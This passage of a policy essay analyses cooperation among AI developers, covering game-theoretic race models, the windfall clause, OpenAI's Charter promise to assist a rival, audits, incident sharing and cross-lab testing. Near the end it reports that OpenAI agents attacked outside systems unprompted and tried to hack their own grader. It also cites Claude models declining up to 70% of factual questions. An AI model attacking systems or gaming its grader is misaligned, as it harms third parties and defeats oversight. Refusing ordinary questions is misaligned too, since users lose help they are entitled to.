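A company that defects against a cooperating rival gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worse than a steady 3. Trusting the wrong rival also does less harm, because the mistake lasts only one round. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues say it can. Cooperating is now the better choice if the rival is more than 40% likely to cooperate. With these payoffs, repetition has this effect if the chance of another round is above one half.

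Askell and colleagues conclude that modeling AI development as a one-round game is more likely to make people too pessimistic about races to the bottom than too optimistic. That seems right for companies that release new models often. But they note that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round. The threat of retaliation in later rounds doesn't deter a company that expects its next system to settle the race, or one that can hide its defection.

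For cooperation to be rational in repeated play, a company needs to believe that its rival will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A rival that is careful whatever others do is perfectly trustworthy, but it gives a purely self-interested competitor no reason to be careful in return.

Gains and losses of trust can both reinforce themselves. Suppose two companies will each cooperate only if they are at least 2/3 confident that the other will, and both are 70% confident. A rumour that the first has cut its testing lowers the second's confidence to 60%, so the second cuts its own testing. The first had cut nothing, but when it sees this it has good reason to stop cooperating too, and both end up with an outcome neither wanted. A visible act of trust can likewise lead each company to trust the other more.

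If two companies only copy each other's last move, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting until one forgives a defection. Some forgiveness therefore makes strategic sense, and Askell and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma in support. But a company that forgives too readily encourages its rival to defect often.

Mistakes like this are likely, because companies' real conduct is harder to interpret than a choice between two options. A company that runs 80% of its usual tests has neither clearly cooperated nor clearly defected, and a penalty can't deter a company that doesn't realise it is defecting. Askell and colleagues add that agreements may be too vague for either side to tell whether the other has kept them. The payoffs are also unknown. Askell and colleagues don't estimate them for any AI company, so the model shows whether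 a change would make a company more or less inclined to cooperate, but not whether the change would be enough to alter its decision.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from the factors. One is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Companies may wrongly think that they can ignore safety risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. They may also care too much about their position relative to others. In the stag hunt above, a company that defects alone gets 3 while its rival gets 0. If it cares only about the difference, it values defecting alone at 3 and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 0, so it has the same incentive to defect as in a prisoner's dilemma. It also helps if companies know that they share a concern. Two companies may both want longer testing, but neither can count on the other until each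 knows what the other wants.

Another strategy is joint research, for instance on shared benchmarks, datasets for safety research, or defences against the misuse of synthetic media. A shared solution to a safety problem makes precautions cheaper, so a company gains less by skipping them and loses less if it alone takes them. Joint research also lets each company see what the others are working on. In 2019 there was little active collaboration of this kind across institutions or borders. Askell and colleagues attribute this to companies' reluctance to publish early, the difficulty of separating research from product plans, security concerns, and language barriers. Joint projects must also comply with competition law.

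The third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions, letting visitors into the lab or paying people to find faults. Askell and colleagues don't want complete openness, which could expose private data or systems that are easy to misuse. They recommend increasing openness in steps. If two companies replace one large disclosure with ten small ones, each risks a tenth as much at any step and can stop if the other doesn't follow. Without some way to check on others, parties may refuse to make an agreement. Some have given this as a reason for rejecting strict rules on autonomous weapons.

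The last strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones. The incentives can be social (praise and criticism), economic, legal, or specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Most would come from governments, customers or funders, but Askell and colleagues add that a company might want to create an incentive for itself as a way of committing to good behaviour.

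The paper links three of these strategies to all five factors and openness to four, which gives little guidance on which strategy to try first. The weights in its condition for rational cooperation are more useful. A company that expects its rival to defect gives little weight to the gains from mutual cooperation, so where trust is low, small reciprocal disclosures and cheaper precautions should do more than reminders of those gains.

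### The windfall clause

An agreement to share the gains can give a company an economic incentive to cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation would bring one company 6 and another 1, while mutual defection would bring each of them 2. The second company has no reason to cooperate, although their combined payoff would be higher if both did. If the first promises to pay it 2 for cooperating, they end up with 4 and 3, and both gain. Askell and colleagues mention that agreements to distribute the economic gains from AI could ease collective action problems, citing work then in preparation.

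*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. The Future of Humanity Institute published the paper, Cullen O'Keefe listed an OpenAI address, and OpenAI was among the funders. In the paper's illustrative version, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the total output of all countries. It gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

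O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of $2.412 trillion and 20% of $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion in total, just under a tenth of its profit.

The main reason for a company to promise a share of extremely large future profits is that the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million, roughly 1.6 times what the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less risk of punitive taxes or expropriation, and these benefits would start as soon as it signed. The promise becomes more expensive as the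 profits become more likely, so companies have to make it before any of them is clearly ahead.

O'Keefe and colleagues were mostly concerned with unemployment and inequality. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the same promise to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and showed how it could make a race safer. If the winner gives away part of the prize, the losers have less reason to mind losing. Pledging a share τ of the prize multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), where w measures how much less the companies value the donation than keeping the money. It is 0 if they value the two equally and 1 if they consider the donation as bad as a disaster.

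The next table applies their formulas to the earlier example of a leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, with w set at 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Second company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 83.3% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

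Even the leader gains from giving away five-sixths of the prize, because it otherwise faces an 80% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. A leader that is far enough ahead to take every precaution anyway has no reason to join, since it would give up money without becoming any safer.

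Another suggestion is that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed. A company that signs alone then loses nothing (its exposure is zero), but one company that refuses to sign can block the whole arrangement.

The table also shows a weakness in the case for safety. Small pledges do very little to change how companies race, and the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch would take only about 10% of a $5 trillion profit. A clause that did change it would have to be much more demanding than the one they expect companies to accept.

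### Would a company keep the promise?

The main objection is that a company rich enough to owe the money could also afford to get out of paying it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that such a company would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world". In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike estimated the imbalance. If lawyers have a generous $10 million to draft a clause that must protect $10 trillion, the company can justify outspending them by a million to one. Leike looked for precedents and found none close to that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two defendants who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

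A reader replied to Leike that legal spending has diminishing returns, and that beyond some point the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence. This is reasonable for an ordinary lawsuit, but less convincing if the company can also lobby to change the law or move its profits around. O'Keefe and colleagues propose defences such as binding parent companies and subsidiaries and giving the recipients a stake in the company, but they don't expect these to close every loophole. Winning in court might not be enough either. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student warns that English courts might strike out a term meant to secure adequate damages because they consider it a penalty.

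Who controls the donations also matters in a race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post criticizing the proposal, argues that in practice managers would probably decide where the money goes. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company might then see their own share fall to 5% of the profits, but gain control over half of all the profits to give to causes of their choice. Many would like that trade, and their rivals would have more reason to fear losing, especially if they disagreed about politics. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that winners and losers value the donations equally. The post proposes that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, which would make that assumption more realistic.

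CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the windfall clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Others would tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to that, but think a voluntary promise is easier to obtain and could benefit people in every country, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it.

O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's structure as a precedent because in 2019 it had become a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn. OpenAI removed that limit when it restructured in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

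By 2026, companies and politicians were discussing shares in AI companies rather than a promise about future profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of companies such as OpenAI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman told Sanders this was too much but supported the general idea. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman later suggested each leading AI company give a 5% stake to US sovereign funds. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve.

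If these stakes work like pledges in Bova and colleagues' model, then in the example above a 5% stake would raise the safety level from 0.20 to 0.21, and a 50% stake would raise it to 0.36. Altman's version would at least apply to all the leading companies, whereas Anthropic's fund is internal to one company. When *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) described the fund, Anthropic had said little about who would receive the money, so its rivals could not know whether they would approve of how it was spent.

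## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

Sharing profits is one way to make losing an AI race less painful. OpenAI had already gone further in its 2018 Charter, promising that if a careful rival gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help that rival.

### What OpenAI promised

The clause is in the Charter's section on long-term safety, where OpenAI says it fears that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

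The promise follows from how OpenAI describes its mission. The company intends to build AGI that is safe and benefits everyone, but it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. A company that actually believes this has little to gain from racing a careful rival that is already ahead.

The promise applies only when a rival is close to building AGI. Until a rival meets the conditions, OpenAI can compete as hard as it likes, so the promise doesn't directly address problems such as the short testing times that newspapers reported in 2025. It also excludes careless rivals, which makes sense because a company that got ahead by skipping tests shouldn't be rewarded with help. But this leaves OpenAI free to race careless rivals, which are the most dangerous ones to race against.

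OpenAI doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" in the Charter. Presumably the project has to share OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity and take precautions seriously. It needn't be a company, so a government laboratory could qualify.

"Success" is ambiguous too. Suppose OpenAI and two equally advanced rivals each have an 80% chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building AGI at all, all three pass the 50% mark. If it means building AGI first, none has more than a one-in-three chance, so the typical trigger can't be met in a close race among three equals, which is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about.

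OpenAI has also defined AGI in more than one way. The Charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay from February 2023, OpenAI described it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The essay added that the first AGI would be just one point on a continuum, with progress probably continuing afterwards. The Charter doesn't address how long OpenAI's assistance should last if progress continues after the first AGI.

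Stopping could mean that OpenAI ends work on more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has, or that it closes the business. Assisting could mean lending the rival some safety researchers, giving it the computing power OpenAI would have used for its own training runs, or handing over OpenAI's models and the methods behind them. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI said the clause was about assisting other organizations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds like the milder end of this range. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, went further in *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, a TED talk recorded that October. He said that if another company was far ahead when AGI was very close, OpenAI would "help them out, join them, in a sense". Sutskever's "far ahead" is a stricter condition than the Charter's, which requires a rival to be ahead but doesn't specify by how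 much.

Leaving the specifics for later was reasonable in 2018, when nobody could know what kind of help a leading project would need. But it means two competitors might have to negotiate something close to a merger in under two years, when each has the most to gain by holding out for better terms.

### Where the clause came from

OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The company describes it as a strategy it had refined over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the company. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said in 2019 that compiling the document took about a year and involved a lot of discussion with employees.

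Brockman presented the clause as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI would not try to overtake a team that was ahead, as long as that team was pursuing the same mission. He added that OpenAI couldn't be the only one to promise this, and that other serious developers should make similar commitments.

Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed for the clause. Tech Brew describes his private notes from those years in its summary of a New Yorker investigation. Amodei called the idea "merge and assist" and wanted OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger.

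This is Amodei's account, reported secondhand, and he now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block the strongest version of the promise 15 months after publishing it. Even with that veto over mergers in place, OpenAI would still have been free to stop training new models or to send its researchers to a rival.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained a separate AGI provision that is easy to confuse with the Charter clause. It said Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The provision concerned who could make money from AGI, not whether OpenAI would race to build it. Willison noted that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

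### What a credible promise does to a race

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Suppose a careful rival leads OpenAI by 0.1. If OpenAI's enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the promise lowers that enmity to 0.2, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

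The leader takes more care because it has less reason to fear that OpenAI will overtake it. Both companies' expected payoffs rise, the leader's from 0.125 to 0.5 and OpenAI's from 0.025 to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation only the second team's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. The leader's own enmity toward OpenAI makes no difference, because the leader is winning anyway. This partly answers the objection that no rival made a matching promise, since OpenAI's promise alone is enough to let the leader take more care when OpenAI is behind. The promise doesn't help when OpenAI is ahead, because the enmity of the companies behind it limits how careful it can be. Brockman therefore had a practical reason to want other developers to make the same promise.

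Another objection is that several projects may be close to AGI at once. Suppose a third company is 0.15 behind the leader, has an enmity of 0.8 and has promised nothing. The table applies the same formula to OpenAI's options.

| OpenAI's choice | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing, with an enmity of 0.8 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Stop competing | 0.19 | 81% |
| Stop, and add 0.1 to the leader's capability | 0.31 | 69% |
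| Stop, and add 0.2 to the leader's capability | 0.44 | 56% |

If OpenAI only stops competing, it achieves little here, because the third company becomes the leader's nearest pursuer. Assisting the leader achieves more because it widens the leader's margin. This supports Amodei's reading of the clause, in which OpenAI would hand over computing power and models as well as safety research. The model omits one benefit of the milder version, because safety research might make precautions easier, so that the leader could take more of them without slowing down.

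OpenAI could respond to a crowded race by helping one careful project get ahead. It would have to choose among companies that might be nearly tied, and those it passed over might look for partners of their own. The clause gives no guidance on either problem because OpenAI wrote it about a single project.

### Whether a rival should believe it

All these benefits depend on the leader believing the promise, and OpenAI could gain by misleading the leader. Suppose the leader thinks that OpenAI's enmity has fallen to 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, but OpenAI's enmity is still 0.8. Letting the leader win is then worth only 0.1 to OpenAI, while overtaking it with a safety level just under 0.4 is worth almost 0.4. In a race without the promise, OpenAI could have expected a payoff of only 0.025. A sensible leader would expect this and ignore the promise, unless breaking it would harm OpenAI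 in some way.

Even a sincere promise to stop competing is easier to make for a company that is behind its rivals. In 2018, OpenAI had far fewer resources than the big technology companies, so it gave up little by promising not to overtake a project that it might have been unable to overtake anyway. In return it could hope for goodwill, recruits who cared about safety, and some part in the winning project if it lost. A company that expects to win gains less from such a promise, which may be one reason why others were slow to copy it.

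The same is true of the windfall clause, which is easy to sign while huge profits are unlikely. In both cases, the best reply is that companies will only make such promises while they expect to give up little, and that a promise made then can still be worth a lot if it holds once the company has much to give up. But something has to hold the company to it, such as what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking one's word.

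At first OpenAI relied mainly on publicity and its staff to hold it to the promise. Brockman said the company hired people who believed in the mission, and that employees often spoke up when they thought it was heading in the wrong direction. If OpenAI openly broke the promise, some of them might leave, which would hurt a company competing for scarce researchers. This protection has probably weakened. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition campaigning to keep OpenAI to its charitable mission, points to significant turnover among the company's safety staff. Tech Brew's summary also mentions insiders who say the Charter no longer guides OpenAI's actions.

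### Who would judge that the time had come

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets the conditions. It would need to estimate how close the rival was to AGI without seeing the rival's unreleased models. The rival might exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI give up, or hide it to avoid attention. OpenAI's directors would also have to judge a competitor careful and well-intentioned when doing so could end their own company's independence.

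Few directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, are independent of the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. They could lose money if OpenAI stopped competing and needed fewer chips.

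The Foundation's own 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation could miss out on the extra shares if OpenAI decided to stop competing.

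There is some evidence that the nonprofit side can restrain the company. Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance. But delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete. Without breaching the Charter, OpenAI could make the promise more believable by naming outside judges in advance, such as a panel of forecasters to estimate the rival's chances of success and independent testers to assess the rival's precautions.

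### Its legal standing

From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's business, and the mission came before profit. Brockman said in 2019 that the company had a fiduciary duty to the Charter and could always do what was right by it, even at the expense of its own stakeholders. In the February 2023 essay, OpenAI listed the clause alongside two other safeguards, the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. The nonprofit could even cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. On paper, then, investors could object to stopping but couldn't prevent it, though the veto that Amodei described would have been a large exception.

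In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have concentrated on charitable work. The proposal didn't mention the Charter, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the clause would have lapsed by default. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to a revised plan. One requires the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

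Sources differ on how firmly this promise binds OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a page about an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the Charter and its "stop and assist" commitment as still binding. But according to Not For Private Gain's statement, which Whitmer also signed, the clause would legally bind OpenAI only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

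The statement is probably the better guide. The coalition had campaigned over the restructuring and had a strong incentive to present the clause as a complete victory. One of its four signatories, Page Hedley, had also worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when the company was preparing the Charter. The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court for ignoring a concession, but they would have to show that the company had failed to follow a principle that specifies only what a typical triggering condition "might be".

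Another concession, which could matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If leaving the race is a safety issue, an objection from investors carries no legal weight. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which supports that reading. If leaving the race is an ordinary business decision, the directors can balance the mission against profit. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", as the coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2026. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, which fits the promise to stop competing, but the coalition describes no power to make the company help anyone else.

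Investors could still resist by removing directors from a board that chose to stop competing, but they couldn't quickly install a board that would start again. After the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors the rest, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation alone appoints the replacements.

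OpenAI's shareholders might not want to oppose a merger with the leader, because they could receive shares in the combined company, and a small stake in the likely winner may be worth more than a large stake in the runner-up. Paying for OpenAI's computing power is a harder problem. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) admits that OpenAI is buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", though a leading rival might be glad to take over those contracts. A merger that changed control of the company would also require 21 days' notice to the attorneys general, who could hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it.

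### From the 2023 merger approach to the 2026 principles

In his October 2023 talk, Sutskever cited the clause as evidence for his prediction that, as AI became more capable, the people building it would see how dramatic AGI was going to be and competitors would cooperate out of self-interest. He gave the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as an early example. If he is right, the promise should become easier to keep as AGI gets closer, although the rewards of winning also grow, which makes it harder to keep.

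In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and looked for a replacement. The Information reported that the board had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic while trying to persuade him to become chief executive. The merger idea made little progress, and the board approached at least four executives about the job, including Amodei.

A merger with Anthropic looks like the "merge and assist" that Amodei had once wanted, but The Information doesn't connect it with the Charter. The board needed a chief executive, and there is no sign that it had judged Anthropic to be closer to AGI, as the clause would have required. The failed approach does show that the rival has to want the help, which the clause doesn't address. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over its commercial turn, and might not want to take on its staff and obligations just when they were about to build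 AGI.

By 2026 some people thought the conditions had been met. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes a post arguing that OpenAI technically meets its own conditions and should stop competing. The post cites Altman's predictions, which now put AGI roughly two years away, and public leaderboards, where OpenAI's main models trailed those of Anthropic and Google.

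The argument is stronger as evidence that the clause is vague than as proof that OpenAI has broken it. A forecast that AGI is two years away doesn't mean that any one rival has a better-than-even chance of building it in that time. Leaderboards compare released models, and a small lead on them is weak evidence of who will reach AGI first. The evidence also points to two companies, and someone would still have to decide whether either is "value-aligned". Anthropic, given its origins, has a good claim to be safety-conscious by OpenAI's standards. Still, a forecast of AGI within two years and a rival's lead in published tests seem like enough reason for OpenAI to at least say how it would apply the clause.

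Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, does not mention stopping work to help a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared it with the 2018 Charter and reported under a subheading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than the evidence, because Altman neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the Charter's clause on assisting a rival on 24 June 2026. Altman also promises that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so by that standard the company should have said so if it had dropped the clause.

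In place of the clause, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with rival developers, governments and international bodies on serious safety or social problems, and that they will have to solve these "before proceeding further". This avoids some of the clause's weaknesses, because it can include several projects at once and nobody has to decide who is ahead or give up a company. But Altman gives no trigger, not even a rough one like the two-year estimate, and he predicts that OpenAI will need to collaborate without promising that it will. OpenAI would also carry on competing once such a period ended.

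The reasoning behind the two documents also differs. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". This belief is a reason to doubt the clause, because pooling the resources of two leading developers would concentrate power. OpenAI had also promised in the Charter to avoid concentrating power, but it evidently thought in 2018 that one careful project with enough time was safer than several in a hurry. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman moved further towards joint restraint by proposing that all the leading labs adopt shared limits on AI capabilities.

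The attorneys general also required OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to confirm that it still stands by the clause and describe what it has done to prepare for carrying it out.

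## How developers can show each other that they keep their word

Even if OpenAI confirmed that it stands by the clause, its rivals would have only its word for it. Most safety promises have this problem, because outsiders can't see what happens inside the company.

### Why trust needs evidence

Askell and colleagues consider openness about beliefs, actions and plans critical to trust. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company cooperates only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. Suppose it is 60% confident, and the rival then announces that it tests its models carefully. A careless rival would make the same announcement, so the company's confidence should stay at 60%. But suppose an outside assessor gives the rival a test that 95% of careful companies and only 30% of careless ones would pass. If the rival passes, the company should be 83% confident (0.57 / (0.57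 + 0.12)), which is enough to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues regard full transparency as neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a company to account. A company could publish all its code, and outsiders might still be unable to tell from it how carefully anyone had tested the system. They recommend step-by-step disclosure, which works only if each side can check that the other has taken its step, and in 2019 there were few ways to do that.

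### What makes a claim verifiable

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues tried to give AI developers ways to show that they keep their word. Two of the five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, worked at OpenAI. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield worked at research centres in Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang at Mila and McGill University in Montreal. By their definition, a verifiable claim must be falsifiable and open to evidence. Unlike "We take safety seriously", the claim "An outside team tested this model for 20 days before release, and we fixed every serious fault it found" qualifies, provided that someone can question the team and see its results.

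More than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles by then. Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind it, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety.

The ten recommendations fall into three groups. The institutional ones cover outside audits, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. The software ones cover audit trails that record how a system was built and used, interpretability research into how models work internally, and techniques for training models without exposing private data. The hardware ones cover secure chips, better measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics, who could then check companies' technical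 claims.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that making claims verifiable has limits. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones. A developer can prove that its model scored well on a particular safety test far more easily than it can prove that the model is safe, but the public mostly cares whether it is safe. Even when a claim can be checked, nobody may check it, and people who discover that it is false may be unable to do anything about it.

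### Third-party auditing

An auditor can check claims that the public can't, such as a developer's claim that it tested a system for security faults or protected users' data. The developer gives the auditor access to confidential records, and the auditor reports whether they match the claim or an independent standard. The records stay confidential, but readers of the report have to trust the auditor.

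The auditor could be a body with government powers, one government agency checking another, or a private organization. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results, though it would have an interest in a good result. Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund outside audits, because nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI. An audit can fail because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, sees only what the developer chooses to show, or has a reason to be lenient. In finance, companies prefer auditors with a good reputation, so auditors have a reason to protect their reputations.

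Developers have gone well beyond a task force. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these tests covered deception, hacking and laboratory work in biology, among other risks. In early 2026, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies instead of one model at a time, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This approach is closer to what a competitor needs to know, since a company can release one well-tested model and be careless with the next. But each participant decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

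Red teaming has spread further than other kinds of outside scrutiny. The wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives scores from a 2025 study of how well 16 companies had kept voluntary commitments made in 2023 and 2024. The companies averaged 62% on red teaming and 34% on third-party reporting, where half scored zero. OpenAI got full marks on both.

### Sharing incidents

Brundage and colleagues use "AI incident" to mean a case in which a system behaves in an undesired or unexpected way that causes or could cause harm. A developer can support its claim that it finds and deals with such incidents by publishing case studies. Other developers can use these to look for the same faults in their own systems, and users and regulators can use them to ask better questions.

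Reporting incidents is itself a collective action problem. Suppose six developers each have one incident to report. A report costs the developer $5 million in bad publicity and saves each of the other five $2 million. If all six report, each loses $5 million and gains $10 million from the others' reports. But each would save $5 million by keeping quiet, whatever the others did.

To protect developers that report incidents, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral organization collect the reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. This works less well when there are only a few leading developers, because rivals may recognize the company from the details. Even regular reporting can't prove that a developer has reported everything. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, had started an incident database by 2020, but its volunteers and contractors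 filled it from public sources, so it contained little that developers had kept private.

The most important test so far came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Outside evaluators, including METR, investigated the incident. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and urged every leading company to act as if this one had been its own.

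Brundage and colleagues hoped incident sharing would do this, but an attack on another company is hard to hide, so reporting one is little evidence that developers also share failures nobody outside has noticed. To find that out, we need someone independent inside the company when things go wrong.

### Measuring computing power

Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, so it is useful to measure how much a developer uses. The developer states how much a project used and supports the figure with records from its data centres. An auditor then compares these records with the company's total computing capacity. If much of that capacity is unaccounted for, the company may be working on something it hasn't disclosed.

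Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is a million chip-days. It tells the auditor that the project used 600,000 of them and everything else used 150,000. The remaining 250,000 might be idle time or a secret training run, so the auditor asks about them. But if the figure for the project could be off by a third in either direction, the unexplained amount could be anywhere from 50,000 to 450,000 chip-days, and the auditor learns much less from it.

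Errors of this kind are likely because developers have no standard way of counting. Modern chips switch between more and less precise arithmetic during the same training run, and the less precise operations need less hardware, so a simple count of operations is misleading. Projects also mix different kinds of chips or start from models already trained by someone else. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked one or more labs to account for a single project in great detail, as an experiment and not as a requirement for everyone. One reason for optimism was that a few operators of very large data centres could introduce a common method for much of the industry.

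In 2020, researchers often published how much computing power they had used to get their results, a practice Brundage and colleagues praised. Commercial pressure discourages it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives computing power as an example of commercially sensitive information it can't always share publicly, and offers evaluators access instead. An auditor could still make the comparison Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but outsiders couldn't repeat it.

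### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings that August. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and relaxed some of the safeguards on its own so that the other could see how the underlying models behaved.

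According to VentureBeat, the models that reason before answering were generally good at resisting attempts to persuade them to break their safety rules. VentureBeat also reported that Anthropic's tests rated o3 as better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning that it behaved more as its developer intended. This finding is more convincing than the same claim from OpenAI would have been, because a company has little reason to invent a result that favours its competitor. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. Declining that often could be careful or unhelpful, depending on what the user wants.

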